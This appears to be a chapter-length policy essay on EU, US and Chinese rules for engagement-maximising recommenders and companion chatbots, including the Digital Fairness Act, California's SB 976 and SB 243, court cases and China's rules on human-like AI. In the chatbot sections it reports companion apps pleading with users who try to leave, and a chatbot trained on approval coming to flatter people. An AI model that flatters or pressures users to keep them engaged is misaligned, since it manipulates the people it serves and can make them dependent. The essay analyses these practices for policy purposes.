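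A test for dependency has to run long enough to detect it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of daily conversation made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A company that tested its chatbot on children for an afternoon could therefore honestly report no problem. A month-long test would be more informative, but it would deliberately expose children to something that might make them dependent. Companies could test on adults first and monitor children after release, but the first children to use the product would then be part of the test.

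The available research on teenagers is inconclusive. Zarkos describes a 2026 experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared matching chatbot replies written in two styles. Adolescents found the more relational style more human, closer and more trustworthy, and those with poorer family relationships or more stress and anxiety tended to prefer it. The experiment shows that wording affects first impressions and suggests who might be most drawn to a companion chatbot, but it doesn't establish that anybody became dependent or that chatbots caused the stress.

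### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. This change would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

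Consumer law mostly protects decisions about buying things, and Ruth buys nothing when she watches another video. The proposal states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues say this settles a point that had emerged over the years in lawyers' readings of the old directive. A design that keeps her watching could then be an unfair practice even if she never spends any money.

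**Interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It is similar to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would close the gap which that article leaves, because it would apply to every trader with an online interface. An annex lists patterns that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* mentions pre-ticked boxes as one of these patterns. It is less clear whether the order of videos in a feed could count as a manipulative interface. If it couldn't, Article 10 would not protect Ruth from a feed that showed her political videos for six months.

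Article 12 would ban advertising that uses profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. Article 13 would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with similar certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

Susser and colleagues imagined a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects are depressed. He would probably break Article 12, because he uses health data. The campaign by Matz and colleagues would probably not break it, because extraversion isn't legally sensitive data. Article 13 would not clearly cover a model that has learned to raise prices at midnight, when Ruth is tired. The trader might not know that she is vulnerable, because the model never labels her that way.

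Article 17 would let people switch off features that encourage excessive use. According to Dagens PS, these include endless scrolling and autoplay, which would stay on until the user turned them off. Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* reports that the rules would also cover chatbots that encourage users to keep coming back.

In the invented example of Ruth's video sessions, turning off autoplay cut her average session from ten videos to four when half the videos were dull. Better recommendations could raise it to eight, and turning off autoplay would not limit the recommender's ability to change what she finds dull.

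**Paid advice.** Article 26 concerns paid recommendations by AI agents, programs that search or buy things on a person's behalf. EU consumer law already requires traders to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. If an assistant has to tell Ruth that the maker of a food mixer pays it, she can treat its advice with more caution. But a label alone wouldn't remove the fee from the assistant's score, so the assistant would still score higher by making her want the mixer. Sibony and colleagues list AI agents as one of the subjects on which the proposal needs more study.

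### What each rule can reach

| Rule | Status | What it reaches | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Interface | Steer people through the ranking |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Objective, but only by disclosure | Publish its criteria and keep its objective |
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | In force | Interface and profile, for minors | Depart from the guidelines and defend its own measures |
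| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force | Any of the four, including the objective | Argue that its assessment and safeguards are adequate |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | Profile | Profile everyone who doesn't choose the other feed |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Proposed | Interface, for minors | Replace a named feature with a new one and dispute its effects |
| KIDS Act, recommender limits | Proposed | Profile, for minors | Train on engagement using less personal data |
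| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Attachment, and profile through memory | Train on approval if the chatbot passes its tests |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Interface | Steer people through the ranking, if that isn't part of the interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Articles 12 and 13 | Proposed | Profile | Exploit adults' weak moments without sensitive data |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Interface | Leave features on for everyone who does nothing |
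| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposed | Objective, where a fee is part of it | Persuade people for reasons other than a fee |

Most of these rules apply to the interface or the user's profile. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a company that has to remove one feature will look for another with the same effect, because its business still depends on engagement.

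Regulating the training objective directly has drawbacks, though. A law that banned training on engagement would also cover a recommender that learns which bread videos a user likes, and officials would have to decide what companies should maximise instead. Rules about interfaces are also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a video starts by itself but would need the company's code and data to see what the system is trained to maximise.

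None of the rules requires a company to measure whether it has changed people's preferences. Of the laws in force, Article 34 comes closest, because it requires platforms to assess their effects on well-being and public debate. A feed that moved millions of people towards politics, as Ruth's did, might count as a risk to public debate, but moving them from baking to celebrity gossip probably would not count as a risk at all.

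Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would require tests for harm to children's emotional development. These could include asking whether children had come to prefer a chatbot to their friends, but the proposal doesn't specify that question, and a company could test for distress or excessive use instead.

The Commission might be able to ask more of platforms without a new law. It could argue that a platform can't assess its recommender's effect on public debate without comparing people who use the recommender with similar people who don't. Freitas-Groff's menu test would be one way to do this, and its sample of about a thousand people per group is small for a company with 45 million users. The platform would probably reply that Article 34 covers harmful effects, not every change in taste. That objection is fair if the recommender changes people's taste for gossip, but weaker if it changes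 their political preferences before an election. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but it doesn't require a platform to run an experiment for them.

### Are the terms too vague?

In August 2025, "addictive design" still had no official definition in EU law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). The proposals add more undefined terms. Roeingh asks when a child's attachment to a chatbot becomes dependency, since a companion is useful partly because it gives comfort, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A company that can't tell what the rules prohibit may remove harmless features, or keep harmful ones and argue about them for years.

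Lists of features are a partial solution. A company can tell whether its product has autoplay without a theory of compulsion, and under the Digital Fairness Act the Commission could update the lists as designs change. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover every unfair practice, online or offline. But a list covers only features that officials have already noticed, and it works less well for a recommender, whose behaviour can change with every round of training while the screen looks the same.

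To apply the general terms, an authority could use Allcott and colleagues' test and ask whether people would choose today to turn a feature off for tomorrow, without having to decide whether anyone is addicted. The test would work less well for young children, or for chatbots, whose dependent users may be the least likely to want a limit.

### Is an off switch enough?

Several members of the European Parliament objected to the off switch as soon as the Commission proposed it. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, told The Brussels Times that hiding a switch in the settings puts the responsibility on users, even though the apps are designed to undermine their ability to choose. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them, and wants recommendations to be unpersonalised by default. Officials had earlier considered turning such features off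 by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

The case for a switch is that many people like autoplay. Someone who puts on cartoons while cooking doesn't want to wash her hands to start each episode. Nearly all adults can judge whether autoplay suits them, and a switch lets each of them choose.

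The experimental evidence supports giving people control but casts doubt on leaving them to find it in the settings. The limits that Allcott and colleagues offered cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, but their surveys guided everyone through setting them. If only one person in twenty found an equally good tool in the settings and got the same benefit, the average reduction across all users would be about 1.1 minutes a day. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because people who look for the tool are probably those who most want it.

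How easily people can undo their choice also matters, and in the experiment they mostly couldn't do so immediately. Mina would happily switch off autoplay at noon, but if she can switch it back on with one tap at midnight, she effectively makes the decision when she wants the next video. The Commission made a similar criticism of TikTok's time-management tools, saying that users could easily dismiss them. A switch that the app offered to every user at the start, and that held until the next morning, would largely meet the objection while leaving the choice with the user.

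### The missing ban on exploiting vulnerability

The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits this ban. Recently bereaved adults and adults in debt would have to rely on more general rules, unless the advertiser used sensitive data.

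Among those general rules, Article 5(3) of the proposal would recognise vulnerability caused by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement, where the old directive referred to infirmity, age and credulity. An authority could use this wording against an advertiser who targets a widow in the month after the funeral, but it would have to argue each case. A breach of Article 12 would automatically be unfair, and National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that the authority wouldn't need to show that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision.

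Restoring the ban would not solve the problem of models that detect moments when people are vulnerable without labelling them as such. If the ban still applied only to traders who knew of the vulnerability, a company could avoid liability by never examining what its model had learned. A ban based on results would be harder to avoid. For example, an authority could check whether an advertising system earns most of its revenue from a few people who buy late at night and return the goods in the morning. Some of these people would be night workers who changed their minds, so the pattern would justify an investigation but not a fine.

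### Too many laws for one feature

Autoplay in a video app on a 16-year-old's phone could fall under Article 28 and the systemic-risk rules of the Digital Services Act, Article 9 of the KIDS Act and Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act. Galissaire reports that if the app also contains a chatbot, the AI Act authorities would supervise the chatbot and the Digital Services Act authorities would supervise the app. National Law Review notes that complying with the KIDS Act would not prove that a platform had met the broader duty to protect minors.

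EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. Their argument has some merit for the largest platforms. The Commission used existing law to tell TikTok that it should change its infinite scroll, screen-time breaks and recommender, and a final decision against TikTok could achieve more than an optional setting would.

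The argument is weaker for smaller platforms, which the rules on systemic risk don't cover, and for games and companion apps that aren't online platforms, which the Digital Services Act doesn't cover at all. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took two years to reach a preliminary view of TikTok's design, and EUobserver argues that new manipulative features appear faster than regulators can deal with the old ones. A rule that treats a named feature as unfair in itself could shorten such cases, because the authority would have less to prove.

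Overlap could also slow enforcement if each authority waited for another to act, or if a company disputed which one was responsible. The KIDS Act calls on the Commission and national authorities to coordinate. They would also need to agree on what information to request. Otherwise, a platform could send its screen-time figures to one regulator, its audit to another and its chatbot tests to a third, and satisfy all three without anyone combining the data to see what had happened to the same child over a year.

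## Rules in the United States and China

In the United States, states and juries have done more about habit-forming feeds than the federal government. California and New York restrict the feeds that companies give children, and both have laws on companion chatbots. People who say an app harmed them can also sue for damages. China has national rules on recommenders and human-like chatbots, and these come closer to prescribing how companies design their models.

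### Children's feeds in California and New York

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars companies from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Davila (2026), the federal judge hearing the companies' challenges to the law, quotes its definition in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. An addictive feed is any feed that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Posts from a creator the viewer has expressly asked to see don't count. An authority therefore only has to show what data a feed uses, not that anyone is addicted to it or harmed by it.

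SB 976 also limits children to an hour a day on a personalised feed, unless a parent changes the setting. This reduces what a company can gain by making a child want more of the feed, because she can't keep using it once the hour is up.

The law does not regulate what companies train their recommenders to maximise. In the earlier invented example, showing Ruth only politics got the most clicks in the long run, and it required no information about her. A company could give every child the same feed, train it to maximise clicks over 100 evenings, and still find that politics got the most. However, it could no longer work out which children to steer, or towards what.

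Until 1 January 2027, SB 976 restricts only what companies show to users they know are minors. After that date, companies must apply the restrictions to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult. Courts have blocked some of the law's provisions, including limits on notifications, but not its rules on feeds. Davila refused twice in August 2026 to suspend those rules, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. An appeals court will probably hear the case in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

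A second California law, AB 1709, is stricter. From 1 January it would stop platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds or autoplay, even if their parents agree. Children could keep their accounts without these features, and the state's attorney general could add other features to the ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026). Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November. TikTok's lawyers give the example of a mother who has set a 30-minute limit and decided that a feed of musicians and science teachers suits her 15-year-old, a decision AB 1709 would override. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the state told a judge on 3 December that it would not voluntarily delay enforcement.

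New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027. It defines an addictive feed in much the same way as SB 976 and also requires a parent's consent for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) explains that the law covers platforms where people spend at least 20 per cent of their time on such feeds, with exemptions for smaller platforms. For example, it would not cover a messaging app whose users spend an hour a day on it and eleven minutes of that, about 18 per cent, watching recommended videos.

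To get consent in New York, a company must first ask the child whether she wants it to contact her parent. If she or the parent refuses, the company must still let her use the service without the personalised feed, according to Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* (2026). It also can't charge her more for refusing. The state's attorney general can take companies to court only after 24 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*.

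### Whether a ranking is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and companies argue that ranking posts is speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of the choices platforms make about which posts to allow and promote as protected expression. The Court did not decide whether this protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

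The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered SB 976 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Writing for the court, Nelson (2025) said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. An algorithm that merely gives people what their behaviour suggests they want "probably is not expressive", the court wrote.

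The court did not rule that personalised feeds lack protection. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, had sued on its members' behalf. Nelson held that a court would need to examine each company's algorithm separately. NetChoice also failed to show that the law's unconstitutional uses would substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

Nelson's treatment of two smaller provisions of SB 976 shows which design rules are easier to defend. One would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court applied its most demanding test because this provision restricts a particular piece of information, and blocked it, noting that California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The other, which makes minors' accounts private by default, survived because it applies whatever the posts are about and because seeking approval from a worldwide audience can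 plausibly become a habit.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and described their own systems. Each argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting, and that the feed expresses human judgement because employees chose engagement as its objective. Davila rejected both arguments in his August order. In his view, the companies let a predictive model decide what is interesting, and the resulting feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, recounts his example: a platform promotes cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its board likes cats.

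If Russell is right about recommenders, comparing a feed to a mirror is wrong, because the feed also changes people's interests. But Davila's conclusion can hold without that comparison. A policy that shows Ruth politics tonight because she will click more next month expresses no more of an opinion about politics than one that shows her whatever she will click on now.

Oddly, under the Ninth Circuit's spectrum, a company that blindly maximises clicks has a weaker claim to protection than an owner who deliberately adjusts the ranking to win users over to his own politics. That may be the right result for free speech, because newspapers also try to persuade their readers. But it means that an American law against changing people's preferences could most easily reach the changes that nobody intended as a message.

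In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), NetChoice argued that the court had read *Moody* too narrowly and given other judges no workable test for when a feed is expressive. The worry about the test is reasonable, because feeds fall on a spectrum. Every large recommender combines predictions of behaviour with some editorial rules, such as removing violent videos, and Nelson's opinion doesn't specify how many such rules would make a feed expressive.

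EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, takes the opposing view in its *Amicus Brief NetChoice v Bonta SB 976* (2025). It argues that algorithms built to maximise engagement are a functional part of the product because they respond to users' behaviour rather than the content of posts. On this view, regulating the feed is more like regulating how a machine works than telling an editor what to print.

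That reply does not address an objection based on users' rights. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 also violates teenagers' right to receive other people's posts. The state can answer that anyone can still find every post by searching for it, but a lonely 16-year-old may not know what to search for, and many people discover communities through recommendations. The objection is stronger against AB 1709, the newer law, because it doesn't let parents restore recommendations as SB 976 does.

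Broad bans on harmful design can also be unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which restricts uses of data that are materially detrimental to a child. Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the code, reports in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court found this restriction too vague because businesses couldn't tell whether it covered "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The court also rejected the code's limits on using dark patterns to collect such data, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*. A general American ban on manipulating preferences would probably have the same problem. SB 976 avoids it by naming the data that a company may not use, but as a result the law applies equally to a feed that harms a child and one that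 teaches her the cello.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. For users they know are minors, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

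New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, likewise requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues.

These laws would do little to prevent users from becoming attached to chatbots. The daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial were too short to trigger a three-hour reminder, yet people given warm chatbots still became more inclined to seek AI companionship. SB 243 also does not prohibit companion apps from pleading with users who say goodbye, a practice De Freitas and colleagues found in such apps.

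An earlier draft of SB 243 came closer by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. If they had kept it, a company that trained its chatbot to increase return visits might have had to change the training. Enforcing it would still have required a way to tell whether users came back because the chatbot had become more useful or because it pressured them to.

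### Trials, settlements and consumer protection

Companies can also face lawsuits after someone is harmed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube responsible for the suffering of a 20-year-old woman who said she had been hooked on them since grade school, and awarded her $6 million. Meta earns about that much every 15 minutes, so one verdict gives it little financial reason to redesign its products.

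But the Daily Record's *Appeals court allows thousands of lawsuits against social media companies* (2026) counts more than 3,000 cases in the federal courts, which at $6 million each would total more than $18 billion. Many will probably fail or settle for less. Each jury faces the baseline problem for a single person, and a verdict in that person's favor doesn't show how much of the harm came from autoplay, the ranking or the posts themselves.

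The companies say these cases are barred by Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs say they are suing over the product's design. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed the companies' appeals as premature, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) explains that the court will wait until after the trials to consider whether the law covers product design, so companies could still overturn verdicts against them. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Curley's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026).

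In August 2026 Meta settled claims by a group of states for up to about $17 billion and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram. Part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, which neither has agreed to do. Meta must give teenagers a default limit of two hours a day, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. It must also mute notifications during school hours, block its apps from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide likes. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make that feed the default.

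This last term weakens one of Meta's arguments against SB 976. In the same month, Meta told the Ninth Circuit that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). Meta has now agreed to build the alternative feed, and the remaining dispute is largely about which users get it by default. Checking every user's age would still be a large task.

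The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Mina could argue that she can't reasonably avoid an app designed to defeat her decision to stop at ten. The company would reply that she can delete the app, and the FTC would need evidence that the injury was more substantial than losing an evening.

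So far, the FTC has had the most success against interfaces that cost people money. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easy. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies with companion-like chatbots to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC issued these orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

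In 2025, the FTC also dropped a proposed limit on how companies could use children's data to prompt children to spend more time online. The limit had been part of its proposed revision of the privacy rules for children under 13.

### China's rules on algorithms and human-like AI

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 requires companies to review their algorithms regularly and forbids models that break the law or violate ethics, for instance by leading users to become addicted or spend too much. It applies to adults as well as children, and to the model as well as the interface. A Chinese version of Ruth's video app could breach Article 8 because of what its recommender had learned, even if none of its buttons misled users.

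Article 17 requires companies to offer either recommendations that don't target users' personal characteristics or an easy way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. Companies must also let users select or delete the labels that the system uses to describe them. But deleting a label, like resetting a feed, doesn't change the user's tastes.

Companies whose recommenders could influence public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In August 2022 the agency published summaries of 30 registered algorithms, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok. The summaries show that large companies complied, but they describe each algorithm's purpose only briefly and don't show whether it leads to compulsive use.

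In November 2024 the regulator and three other agencies began a campaign that went further, telling platforms to recommend a wider range of material and not to draw people into compulsive use with streams of nearly identical posts. The campaign is evidence that officials use the rule, but not that users' habits changed. Variety is also an imperfect remedy, because a varied feed can still keep people up at night. The fine for breaching Article 8 is at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can also make a platform suspend updates, which would cost a large platform far more.

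China's separate rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft, whose wording may differ from that of the rules in force, said that companies must not make it a design goal to replace social relationships, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. A companion chatbot that pleaded with a user to stay could break this last requirement, even if it delayed the user only briefly.

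A ban on certain design goals regulates a system's purpose, which American law avoids doing. But a company can deny such a goal more easily than anyone can prove it. A company that rewards its chatbot for users' approval can truthfully say that it never aimed to make them dependent, just as OpenAI did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. The duty to detect dependence helps because it applies whatever the company intended. However, it also requires the company to monitor users' emotions, and the company could use the same records to exploit those users.

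The same provisions extend the state's control over what people see. The 2022 rules require recommenders to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", the Communist Party's term for uplifting and politically acceptable material. Platforms must display such material prominently, for example on home pages and lists of popular searches. The draft on human-like AI also required training data to conform to "socialist core values". An official with the power to demand changes to an addictive model can also use it against a model that shows users too much about a strike or protest, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applied.

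This matters for preferences as well as free speech, because China's rules limit a company's power to shape its users but still let the state shape them through the same feed. If a recommender shows people more official news every evening, some may come to like it, for the same reasons Ruth came to like politics. The company gains no clicks from this change, so removing the incentive to maximise engagement would not prevent it.

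### What a company has to change

Disclosure and off switches leave a recommender or chatbot as it was for everybody who does nothing. Setting these aside gives a shorter list of duties:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the company must change | What it can leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Courts have left the feed rules standing; wider age duties start 1 January | The data that feeds use for minors, without a parent's consent | The training objective |
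| California, AB 1709 | Due 1 January; under challenge | Personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s | The training objective |
| New York, SAFE for Kids | Due 25 January | The data that feeds use for minors, and night notifications, without a parent's consent | The training objective |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Replies about suicide, and sexual content for minors | Training on approval or return visits |
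| Meta's settlement with states | Agreed in August | Time limits, night access and notifications for teenagers | How the personalised feed ranks posts |
| China, 2022 provisions | In force | Models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending | Engagement as an objective, if officials accept the results |
| China, human-like AI rules (duties from the draft) | In force since 15 July | Design goals of dependence, and obstacles to leaving | Training on approval, if it doesn't aim at or cause dependence |

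American state laws mostly restrict what information about children a system may use, while China also regulates how a model may affect adults. As written, the Chinese rules therefore require deeper changes. Of the provisions in the table that are in force, only Article 8 could oblige a company to retrain a recommender because of its effect on adults.

In practice, the American rules may be easier to rely on. A 15-year-old's parents could test whether her feed responds to what she watches by comparing it with a friend's. If a company challenges the rule in court, a judge has to give public reasons for upholding it. China's rules set no measure of addiction and don't require a company to publish a comparison with people who used a different feed, so nobody outside the company and its regulator can easily check whether a recommender has stopped encouraging addiction. California doesn't require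 such a comparison either, but its under-16 ban could provide one if it takes effect, because children just above and just below the age limit would use the same apps with different feeds.
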